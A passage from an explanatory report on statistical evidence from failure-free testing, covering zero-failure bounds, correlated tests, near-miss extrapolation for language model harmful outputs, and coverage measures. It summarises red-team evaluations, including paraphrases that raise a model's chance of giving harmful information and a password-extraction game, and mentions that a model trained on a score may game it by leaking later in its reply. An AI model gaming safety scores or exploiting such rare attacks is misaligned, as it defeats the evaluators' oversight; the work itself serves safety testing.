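| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% |

The middle column is the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 adversarial prompts. Zero failures on all of them gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57%, or one harmful answer in 174. This is decent evidence against a failure rate of one in a hundred, but a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would pass more often than not. A model with a failure rate equal to the bound would give about 5,700 harmful answers to a million prompts of the same sort.

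Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%. None has the 2,995 needed for a rate of 0.1%. The largest suite in the audit, with 2,100 items, makes the group look slightly better than it is, because it consists of multiple-choice questions about safety and does not try to provoke harmful answers. The smallest, with 250, checks whether models refuse harmless requests. Kaur acknowledges both points and includes the suites because developers cite all eight to support the same kind of release decision.

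A test suite large enough to bound one model's failure rate at 1% can be far too small to show that a new model has reduced the rate from 1% to 0.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, a laboratory needs about 3,679 prompts for each model.

### Rates too low to test

Some systems have to fail so rarely that testing cannot show it. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), made this argument for software. Littlewood and Strigini recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that they were responding to a requirement for some safety-critical systems to fail with a probability below one in a billion per hour. Showing this by the rule of three takes three billion hours without a failure,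 or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies side by side would reduce the time to about 340 years, during which no copy could fail and nobody could change the software.

Both papers considered ways around this and rejected them. One is to have separate teams each write the same program, then run the versions together. If three versions each fail once in a thousand hours, and do so independently, all three fail together once in a billion hours, and testing each version for a rate of one in a thousand is feasible. But the billion-hour figure depends on the failures being independent, and checking that directly means measuring how often all three versions fail at once, which again takes billions of hours. Another way is to extrapolate from the rate at which developers have been finding and fixing faults, but Butler and Finelli concluded that this does not remove the need for excessive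 testing either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, yet also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Prior confidence reduces the testing needed by less than one might hope. With a very low ε, a θ of 90% cuts the number of clean runs to about a quarter of the classical figure, so 340,000 years becomes 85,000. An assessor who could justify a θ of 95% would need no tests, but the conclusion would then rest entirely on the earlier evidence.

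Self-driving cars have a less extreme target but are still hard to test. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far an autonomous car would have to drive without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than twelve years to cover it. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. The required distance was 69 million miles for an assessor already 90% confident that the car was a hundred times safer than human drivers, and 476 million for one only 10% confident.

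By August 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads, about 7% of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and its annual mileage was rising. A large enough fleet will eventually drive that far, but these bounds describe one unchanging car that has had no fatality, and developers keep updating the software as the miles accumulate. Zhao and colleagues asked how much an old version's record reduces the testing a new one needs. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million clean miles, and the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no more dangerous. The new version then needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than the old version needed from scratch. The assessor started with 90% prior confidence that the old version met its safety goal, but for the new version has replaced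 that with a weaker belief about how the two compare. Developers of AI agents have the same problem because they often change the underlying model.

Miles are easier to accumulate in simulation. By the same date, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 36 times the RAND figure. But a bound calculated from those miles applies only to traffic in the simulator.

Kaur sets a comparable limit for AI test prompts. Suppose a laboratory can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, and wants finding zero failures to halve the odds that a model has a given harm rate rather than half that rate. If the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, finding zero failures can't shift the odds that much. For categories of harm that may be this rare, Kaur recommends seeking another kind of evidence instead of asking for longer lists of prompts.

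### Failures that the checker misses

All the bounds so far assume that somebody notices every failure. Ladkin lists this among the conditions for using them, and adds that one failure can mask another, so masked failures have to be found and recorded too.

Let s be the share of failures that the checker notices. A run then produces a recorded failure with probability s × p, and n runs produce none with probability (1 − sp)^n. Solving as before,

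p = (1 − α^(1/n)) / s, or roughly 3 / (s × n).

If the checker detects half of all failures, the marketplace team's bound after 1,000 clean runs doubles to 0.6%. If it detects a tenth, the bound is 3%. The checker can miss failures even in the marketplace, where defaults are a matter of record. Suppose the simulator logs a default only when the creditor files a claim. The checker would then be most likely to miss the worst failures, because in a long chain some of the creditors have themselves collapsed and file nothing. A chain of twelve could appear in the log as a chain of seven.

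The team can estimate s from planted chains of defaults, as it would a detection rate. If the checker flags 18 of 20, the 95% interval for s again starts at 0.68, and dividing the zero-failure bound by 0.68 gives a bound of 0.44%. The team should also lower its stated confidence, because it could now be wrong about s as well as p. The lower end of the interval for s is too high at most 2.5% of the time, and the zero-failure bound is too low at most 5% of the time, so the combined bound has at least 92.5% confidence.

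This correction assumes that s is a single known share. If the checker catches every chain that starts with a missed supplier payment and none that starts with a refund, s depends on how common the refund chains are, and a clean log contains no information about that. The checker also determines what counts as a failure in the bound. Kaur points out that a judge that also flags borderline answers raises the measured harm rate even if the model is unchanged. A laboratory that reports a bound should therefore report the scoring rule with it.

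### Runs that resemble one another

Independence requires a proper reset between tests. Ladkin's model case is a nuclear plant's protection system, which returns to the same initial state after every demand, so one response does not affect the next. General-purpose software is harder to reset than it looks. Ladkin passes on a story that Linux leaves part of its memory uncleared at startup to seed its random-number generator, so even a reboot does not return it to a defined state. In the marketplace, agents that keep notes from one simulated quarter to the next would break independence in the same way.

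Runs can also be too similar. If the team writes 40 scenarios for customer demand and runs each of them 25 times, it has 1,000 runs, but a scenario that is easy once is likely to be easy every time. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Here m is the number of runs in each cluster, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same cluster, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an *effective sample size*. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size for the 1,000 runs is about 294 and the bound rises from 0.3% to 1%. With ρ = 1, the effective sample size is 40, one for each scenario, and the bound is about 7%.

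Kaur recommends this correction for lists of test prompts, which often consist of paraphrases of a few templates, but calls it a first-order approximation. A more careful method draws each cluster's failure probability from a beta distribution. For the 40 scenarios with ρ = 0.1, it gives a bound of about 0.6%. Both methods raise the bound, but by quite different amounts.

A record with no failures also leaves ρ unknown, because the team cannot estimate a correlation when every run has the same outcome. They would have to estimate ρ from a milder outcome that does vary, such as chains of two or three defaults, and assume that chains of ten cluster to the same degree.

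Published results often omit the information readers need to calculate these bounds. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a language model from Anthropic. The card reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. Readers can calculate a usable interval for the share of prompts that lead to harmful responses. They can't calculate the share of responses that are harmful from the card's figures, though responses are what users receive.

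### Doubt about independence

An assessor can treat the independence of the tests as uncertain instead of assuming a value for the correlation. Salako and Zhao (2022) do this in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, with a model that adds one parameter, λ, to the usual one. As before, p is the chance that any given test fails, and λ is the chance that a failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if λ equals p, while a larger λ means that failures cluster, as do successes.

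The extreme case is λ = 1, where every test repeats the outcome of the first. A system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands then passes its first test with probability about 0.9999. If it passes that test, it passes all the others too, so a million clean tests are no better evidence than one. This case is meant to represent real situations, such as a test set in which every test is too easy, or a checker that cannot detect the failure.

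A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the conclusion drawn from zero failures. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, an assessor is 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The assessor also gives a 1% probability to the tests being positively correlated. Salako and Zhao's method assigns that 1% to the worst case, a system just worse than the required bound whose tests all have the same outcome.

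| Clean tests | Confidence in the bound, independence certain | Confidence in the bound, 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

Confidence rises, peaks and then collapses as the tests accumulate, even though every test succeeds. The good system in this calculation fails once in 100,000 demands on average, so its chance of getting through a million demands without a failure is only about 1 in 22,000. The correlated system's chance is 0.9999. A long enough record of successes is therefore much better explained by tests that can't fail than by a system that rarely fails.

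A few failures can therefore help the assessor in the long run. A record with both failures and successes rules out the extreme hypothesis that all tests have the same outcome. A long enough run of successes then supports a low failure probability, and Salako and Zhao show confidence rising towards certainty in an example with self-driving cars. However, each additional failure greatly increases the number of successes needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. If the assessor began with too much confidence in positive correlation, even a few isolated failures leave confidence in a low failure probability at zero, however long testing continues.

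The collapse in the table is a worst case. It happens partly because the prior gave no probability to failure rates below one in 100,000, which ruled out a very safe system as an explanation for the results. If the same 75% is confidence that the system has no faults, confidence levels off at about 98.7% instead of falling. For a complex system that certainly has some faults, an assessor would have to defend a belief in a very low failure rate, which is the kind of claim the tests were supposed to establish.

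The marketplace team can test its search without waiting for a real failure. It can plant chains of ten defaults to see whether the checker detects them. It can also run the same 1,000 situations on a copy of the marketplace with looser credit limits. If no chain of ten forms there either, the situations are probably too mild to cause one, and finding none in the original run is weak evidence about the marketplace.

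## Using near misses to estimate failures that have not occurred

A failure count doesn't distinguish runs that nearly failed from runs that came nowhere close. Suppose two marketplaces each complete 1,000 random runs without a failure, defined as a chain of ten defaults. The first never has a chain longer than three, while in the second dozens of runs reach six defaults and two reach nine. Both have a zero-failure bound of 0.3%, but anyone who had read the logs would rather release the first.

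The count leaves out each run's *margin*, the miss distance that adaptive stress testing uses to steer its search. In the marketplace, the margin is ten minus the length of the longest chain. In a driving simulator, it could be the smallest distance between the test car and any other vehicle. A *near miss* is a run with a small margin that did not fail. The team can also use the margins from its random runs to estimate how often a failure would occur.

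### Extending the tail of a distribution

Suppose that 81 of the 1,000 runs had a chain of at least three defaults, 27 had at least four, 9 had at least five, 3 had at least six, and one reached seven. Each further default divides the count by three. If that pattern continues, a chain of ten would occur in one run in 27,000, a rate about 80 times lower than the zero-failure bound. Unlike the bound, this estimate depends entirely on the pattern continuing.

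*Extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values, gives some reason to expect a pattern. For many quantities, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions, whatever the ordinary values look like. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (Baez, Frias and colleagues, 2025) describes these families. In the Gumbel family, the probability of exceeding a level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises. In a heavy-tailed family it falls more slowly, as a power of the level, and in the third family the values have a fixed maximum. To use the theory, a statistician picks a high threshold, fits a curve to the values above it, and extends the curve. The threshold must be high enough to exclude ordinary values that don't belong to the tail, but low enough to leave enough points to fit.

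A handful of near misses is rarely enough to identify the right family of curves. A heavy-tailed curve through the marketplace's counts at five and seven defaults predicts 2.7 runs at six, which is indistinguishable from the observed 3. But it puts the probability of a chain of ten at about 1 in 10,000, while the exponential curve puts it at 1 in 27,000. For a chain of twenty, the heavy-tailed curve gives about 1 in a million and the exponential curve 1 in 1.6 billion. If a marketplace rule stops every chain at eight, the true probability is zero for both lengths.

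Baez and colleagues used the theory to decide when to stop *fuzzing*, which means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs. Their fuzzer ran a program twice on inputs that differed only in a secret, such as a stored password, and looked for a large difference in the number of instructions executed. Such a difference could let an attacker work out the secret by timing the program. In one password checker, the largest difference over the first 3,226 inputs was 69 instructions. The forecast for the next 20,000 inputs was 73, with an interval from 48 to 99, and the fuzzer then found a difference of 96. The average forecasts were too high on all nine larger Java programs, by between 33% and 207%, and too low on six of fourteen smaller ones.

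A fuzzer bases new inputs on earlier results, so its samples are not independent. Baez and colleagues therefore claim to predict only what the same fuzzing campaign would find if it continued, not the program's worst case. The same limit applies to the marketplace team's guided search. Its margins show how close that search came to a failure, but the team can't extrapolate from them to the probability of failure in deployment.

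### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A single answer from a language model is often either harmful or harmless, with no obvious measure of how close a harmless one came to being harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets such a measure from the probability of a harmful answer. The *elicitation probability* of a query, written r here, is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with r = 0.001 produces a harmful answer about once in a thousand attempts. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass, even though the query is much closer to failure than one with r = 0.000001.

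The method converts each r into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln r),

which spreads the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. An r of one in a million has a score of −2.6, an r of 0.01 has −1.5, and an r of 0.5 has 0.37. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores have a tail of the Gumbel kind, so that for high scores

ln(share of queries scoring at least ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. To forecast the worst of n queries in deployment, they set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. They then convert this score back into a probability, which is the forecast.

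Suppose the fit to 900 queries gives a = −5.76 and b = −17.16 (invented figures). Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then raises the highest score by 0.4.

| Number of queries | Score that one query in that many reaches | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | −2.2 | 0.012% |
| 900 | −1.8 | 0.24% |
| 9,000 | −1.4 | 1.7% |
| 90,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |

The worst query in the evaluation would produce a harmful answer about once in 400 attempts. The forecast for the worst of 90,000 queries is about once in 15 attempts.

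To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic released in 2024, and their base models. In most experiments, r was the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence containing the harmful information, which can be computed from its output probabilities without sampling. They then split the queries into small evaluation sets and large deployment sets and compared each forecast with the true maximum.

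Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Over all combinations of evaluation and deployment size, 72% were. The typical error across these combinations was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts outside a factor of ten must often have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. The method still did better than the baseline, a log-normal model of −ln r, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The baseline's typical error was a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line, and underestimating is the more dangerous mistake before a release.

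We can use the same forecasts to estimate the chance that at least one of n queries, each asked once, produces the harmful answer. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce it. If 100,000 queries each have r = 0.00001, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

One fixed sentence is a poor stand-in for harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. When no evaluation query had an r above 0.5 but some deployment query did, the forecast correctly predicted that deployment would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases. They never tested a deployment more than about a thousand times larger than the evaluation, and they drew both sets of queries from the same distribution.

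### Later tests of the forecast

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed query. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the samples to recover the original model's probabilities. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly. Using these estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 queries, they predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70% well. This was an easy test of extrapolation, because the unseen set was only about twice the size of the evaluation set and the queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 questions, so a random split puts versions of nearly every question on both sides.

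For one harmful question, the model Phi-4 had an elicitation probability of about one in a million, but an innocent-looking paraphrase raised it to 19%. A team that measures the margin for one wording therefore knows little about the margins for similar wordings.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) gave the straight-line forecast a harder test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, using toxic prompts from real users in WildChat. They took r to be the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

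In their analysis, the error can go either way. The method treats the highest of 900 scores as one that about one query in 900 reaches. On a logarithmic scale, the highest score is on average rarer than that, so the fitted line climbs too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues underestimated only 34% of the time. Curvature in the tail also pushes the forecast too low if the tail bends upwards, or too high if it flattens. In a separate experiment with a similar offensive-word score, Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were too low on average from 1,000 prompts and too high from 5,000 or 25,000, so a developer can't simply add a standard correction.

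The forecast also fails if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the evaluation missed. Schwarzer and Niekum built such a case by telling a model to keep a password secret and testing it with prompts that tried to extract it. Most prompts were moderately difficult, but 0.32% were far more effective attacks. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the evaluation set contained none, all ten points on the line came from ordinary prompts, so the line could describe only those. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a better extrapolation method can't fix this if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

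They propose changing the model instead, by training it until the forecast becomes accurate. In the password game, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. But a model trained to lower a score may do so without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. They checked longer replies for this and found no leaks, but they checked only models of up to four billion parameters.

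### Chains of defaults

The marketplace has its own version of the rare kind of input. A *branching process* is a simple model of a chain in which each event causes more events of the same type. Suppose every run starts with one default, and each default causes m further defaults on average. If m is below 1, the chain eventually stops, and its average length is 1/(1 − m). If the number of further defaults follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the probability that exactly k agents default is

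e^(−mk) × (mk)^(k − 1) / k!.

Adding up these probabilities gives the following figures.

| Further defaults per default (m) | Average length of chain | Runs per 1,000 reaching five | Runs per 1,000 reaching ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 4.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 81 | 14 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 310 | 186 |

The formula is exact only if there are always more agents left to default. That isn't true in a population of 30, but the error is small compared with the differences between the rows. Raising m from 0.2 to 0.9 makes a chain of ten about 6,000 times as likely.

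Extending the tail works well if m stays at 0.2. On average, about 14 of the team's 1,000 runs reach four defaults and 1.6 reach six. Extending a straight line through the logarithms of those two counts gives a probability of 1 in 48,000 for a chain of ten, compared with the true figure of 1 in 32,000.

Now suppose that in one run in 2,000, a shock to demand empties most agents' cash reserves at once, and m rises to 0.9. A batch of 1,000 runs has a 61% chance of containing no such shock. In that case, the team would see the same mild chains and make the same forecast of 1 in 48,000. But the true failure probability would be about 1 in 8,000, six times higher, and three quarters of the failures would come from a condition the team has never observed. If the shock became common after release, the forecast would be too low by a factor of thousands.

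The shape of the tail also changes. Well below m = 1, the probability of a long chain falls exponentially with its length. At m = 1, it falls only with the square root of the length, so a chain four times as long is half as likely. A curve the team fitted to mild runs would therefore have the wrong functional form at m = 1.

m can also rise within a single run. Each default leaves creditors with less cash, so the eighth default may bring down more agents than the second did. Most of the evidence in mild runs is about first and second defaults, when reserves are still full.

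The team can still use near misses to measure m directly. With m = 0.2, 1,000 runs contain about 1,250 defaults, of which 250 were caused by earlier defaults, and 250 divided by 1,250 is 0.2. The team can repeat the measurement with weaker demand or smaller reserves. If m rises from 0.2 to 0.5 after a modest drop in sales, the team has found the danger without waiting for the rare shock to occur in a random run.

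### When extrapolation is justified

The near misses and the failures have to come from the same mechanism. The distances between cars in neighbouring lanes may help to estimate how often a car drifts into the next lane, but not how often a driver runs a red light. The marketplace team could sort its chains by what started them and extend each tail separately, but this would only keep it from mixing up mechanisms it already knows about.

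The margin also has to shrink smoothly on the way to failure. Baez and colleagues warn that their method works less well when the measure takes fewer distinct values, and that a plain pass or fail gives no magnitude to extrapolate from. Chain length is already a coarse measure, and a marketplace rule could make it worse. If the operator froze all payments after the sixth default, most chains might stop at six, but in some runs the freeze could leave every remaining creditor unpaid. Those chains would jump from six defaults to thirty, so the number of runs that reached six could not be used to estimate the number that reached ten.

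Finally, the situations must arise as often in deployment as in testing. A change in the population mix would break this condition. In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others. The squared error rose from about 3 to about 14.

The team can test part of this on its own data by fitting the tail to 100 runs and forecasting the longest chain in the other 900. A bad forecast is a good reason to abandon the method, but an accurate one is weaker evidence for keeping it, because the other 900 runs probably don't contain a one-in-2,000 shock either.

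The marketplace team could also use near misses without extending a curve. One method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) writes the probability of a rare event as a product of larger probabilities. The team could save the state of each run that reached four defaults, restart the simulator from those states many times, and count how often the chain reached seven. It would then restart from seven and count how often the chain reached ten. With m = 0.2, the probabilities of reaching four, then seven, then ten are about 1.4%, 4.1% and 5.4%, which multiply to about 1 in 32,000. The team would also see actual failures at the last stage. But if none of the original runs included the shock to demand, the restarted runs would probably miss it too.

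## What coverage measures count, and what full coverage leaves out

If the team's 1,000 random runs never include the rare shock to demand, neither the zero-failure bound nor a curve fitted to the near misses will show that it went untested. A checklist of the kinds of demand to try would show this, because the line for that shock would be blank.

*Coverage* is the share of such a list that the tests have exercised:

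coverage = listed items that at least one test exercised / all listed items.

Someone has to choose the list of items to cover, and that choice can determine the coverage figure. If the list is the four agent types, a single run that includes all of them gives 100% coverage. If it is the possible population mixes (how many agents of each type are present), it has 5,456 items, and 1,000 runs cover at most 18% of them. If it is every way of assigning types to the 30 agents, the same 1,000 runs cover less than a trillionth of 1%.

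Alexander and colleagues proposed in 2015 that a coverage measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) repeat both conditions in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*. Kilometres driven don't qualify, because a car can always drive further. The number of failures found doesn't either, because nobody knows the total.

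Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, add that another test should never lower coverage, and that the order of the tests shouldn't matter. They were criticising Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure based on how much the outputs of a neural network's units (neurons) vary from test to test. If a neuron's output is +10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the first two tests are still in the set. The measure's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests, by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell how much remains to cover.

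### What testers put on the list

*Requirements coverage* counts the requirements that the tests have exercised. If the marketplace must suspend any agent that misses two payments, a run in which every agent pays on time satisfies the rule but doesn't cover it. In *Adaptive Testing for Specification Coverage*, Bartocci, Bloem and colleagues (2020) turn a requirement into a diagram of states and the transitions between them. In a small example, two tests visit three of five states (60%) and five of 14 transitions (36%). Both tests pass, although the system violates the requirement on other inputs.

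*Situation coverage* and *scenario coverage* count the circumstances tested. *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) uses "situation" for the configuration before the simulation starts and "scenario" for how events then develop. If the marketplace team lists 20 scenarios, such as the largest buyer going bankrupt in week three, and runs 15 of them, its scenario coverage is 75%. Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, explain why counting the lines of code that tests execute isn't enough. If nobody wrote code for overtaking an unusually wide vehicle, tests can execute every line without the car meeting one.

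Testers can divide the range of a numerical quantity into intervals, or *bins*, and count the bins that contain at least one test. If demand has five bins and the tests reach four, coverage is 80%. Full coverage is easy to reach when each quantity is counted separately. With 30 quantities of five bins each, five runs are enough. The first run puts every quantity in its lowest bin, the second puts every quantity in the next, and so on. These runs try only five of the 5^30 combinations of bins.

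*t-way coverage* counts combinations of t quantities at a time. If each of k quantities has v possible values, the list has

C(k, t) × v^t

items, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t quantities from k. Suppose demand is weak or strong, credit is tight or loose, and deliveries are punctual or late. There are three pairs of quantities with four combinations each, so the two-way list has 12 items. Four runs cover them all.

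| Run | Demand | Credit | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weak | Tight | Punctual |
| 2 | Weak | Loose | Late |
| 3 | Strong | Tight | Late |
| 4 | Strong | Loose | Punctual |

The runs have 100% two-way coverage but only 50% three-way coverage. They would expose a failure that needs weak demand, loose credit and late deliveries, but not one that needs weak demand, loose credit and punctual deliveries.

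*WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for driving simulators, takes a weighted average of the coverage of single categories and the coverage of selected pairs. If the tests cover all the single categories but only 40% of the pairs, they score 70% with equal weights and 94% with a weight of 0.9 on the single categories. A reader who sees only the combined score can't tell how many of the pairs were covered.

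Geometric measures need no bins. They treat each situation as a point in space and find the point farthest from any test:

r = the largest distance from any point to its nearest test.

For tests at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, r is 0.2, because the points farthest from any test, 0.3 and 0.7, are each 0.2 from the nearest one. Smaller values are better because r is a distance, not a share.

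### A complete database and the tests drawn from it

Developers of self-driving cars often take test scenarios from recordings of real traffic. De Gelder and colleagues ask whether a set of such scenarios covers the conditions engineers designed the car for, and whether it covers everything relevant in the recordings. They used drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the test car and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in.

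They also labelled the scenarios with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane left". To measure coverage, they set a target of n scenarios for each combination of tag and category, scored each combination as min(n, number found)/n, and averaged the scores. With n = 10, coverage was 100%.

However, only about 75% of the moments in the recordings belonged to any scenario. In the remaining 25%, either no other vehicle was nearby or none matched any of the ten descriptions. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding one category, "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", would raise coverage to 100%. They also warn that very general categories, such as "driving on motorway", could do the same and still miss important details.

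These percentages describe the database, not the tests drawn from it. Only 819 of its 237,497 scenarios, about one in 290, have the car merging into an occupied lane. If a tester draws 100 scenarios at random, there is a 71% chance that none is a merge, so the tests can miss a category even though the database covers all ten. Anyone claiming "100% scenario coverage" therefore has to specify whether they mean the database or the tests. De Gelder and colleagues add that coverage can also fall short earlier, because the conditions engineers designed the car for may not include all those it meets on the road.

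### When a grid proves that no failure exists

Full coverage usually shows only that the tests reached every item on the list. But if the safety margin can't change faster than a known rate, a fine enough grid of tests can prove there are no failures between the tested points.

Let m(x) be the margin in situation x, with failure at zero or below, and let L be the most that the margin can change per unit of distance. Every situation lies within distance r of some test t, so

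m(x) ≥ m(t) − L × r.

If the margin in every test is larger than L × r, m(x) is above zero everywhere.

Suppose a driving simulator varies the speed of the car ahead and the moment it brakes, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The margin is the smallest gap between the two cars during a run. Engineers know that changing one or both quantities by up to 0.1 changes the margin by at most 2 metres. They place tests at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on each scale, 25 in all, so every situation is within 0.1 of a test on both scales. If the margin is above 2 metres in all 25 runs, no combination of speed and braking time within these ranges can cause a collision.

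The same spacing in d dimensions takes 5^d tests.

| Quantities varied (d) | Tests needed | Time at a million runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | About 10 seconds |
| 30 | 9.3 × 10^20 | About 30 million years |

Rearranging the tests can't reduce these numbers. Each test covers at most a cube with sides of 0.2, which has a volume of 0.2^d, so covering the unit cube takes at least 5^d tests. The numbers are higher if distance means straight-line distance instead of the largest difference on any one scale.

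The opening cash reserves of the marketplace's 30 agents alone give the search space 30 dimensions, and a thousand runs cover about one part in 10^18 of it. If only two of the reserves mattered, 25 tests would be enough, but the team would have to know which two.

The marketplace also breaks the condition on the margin. An agent one cent short of a $100 bill defaults, and its creditors may then default as well. The team's margin counts defaults, so it changes in whole numbers and has no maximum rate of change unless it is constant. Language models' behaviour can change just as abruptly, as Angell and colleagues found when they paraphrased a harmful question. The team also can't estimate L from its own tests and treat the result as a proof. Differences between neighbouring tests give only a lower bound on L, because the margin could drop sharply between them.

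### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

Without such a guarantee, the case for coverage is empirical. If sets of tests with higher coverage find more faults, high coverage makes a clean result more convincing. The best-known study of this in ordinary software is Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They built 31,000 sets of tests for five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines, drawing at random from the developers' own tests. They measured each set's code coverage in three ways and counted the planted faults it caught.

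Across test sets of different sizes, coverage and the number of faults caught had a rank correlation between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely. But larger sets have higher coverage and also catch more faults. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was usually low to moderate. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative there. Stricter kinds of code coverage predicted the number of faults caught little better than the simplest kind, the share of statements executed.

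Whether to hold size fixed depends on the decision. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) argues that developers usually have only one set of tests to judge and seldom compare several for the same program. Across many open-source projects, it found that statement coverage best predicted how many planted faults a set would catch. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015) also points to the strong correlation that Inozemtseva and Holmes found before they controlled for size. If the marketplace team wants to know whether its tests are thorough, it matters little whether their strength comes from number or variety. If the team has only 1,000 more runs and must choose which ones to do, the relevant comparison is between sets of equal size. Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) later proposed a method for assessing how well a set of test goals represents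 a given fault.

For neural networks, researchers adapted code coverage into *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons that the tests activate beyond a chosen threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a six-neuron network in which the same activity yields 67% coverage with a threshold of 0 and 17% with 0.75.

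To test neuron coverage, Harel-Canada and colleagues modified two algorithms that alter images to make a network misclassify them, so that the algorithms would also try to activate more neurons. They generated 2,095 sets of tests for eight networks and counted every successful attack as a defect. Of 64 combinations of network, algorithm and threshold, only two showed a strong positive correlation between neuron coverage and attack success, while 33 showed a negative one. The average success rate fell from 65% with no reward for varied activity to 35% with the largest reward. Part of that fall may come from giving one algorithm two goals, and the researchers claim only a lack of correlation, not that coverage causes tests to fail. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that earlier results looked better because researchers credited high coverage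 with finding faults that the attack algorithms had more likely found.

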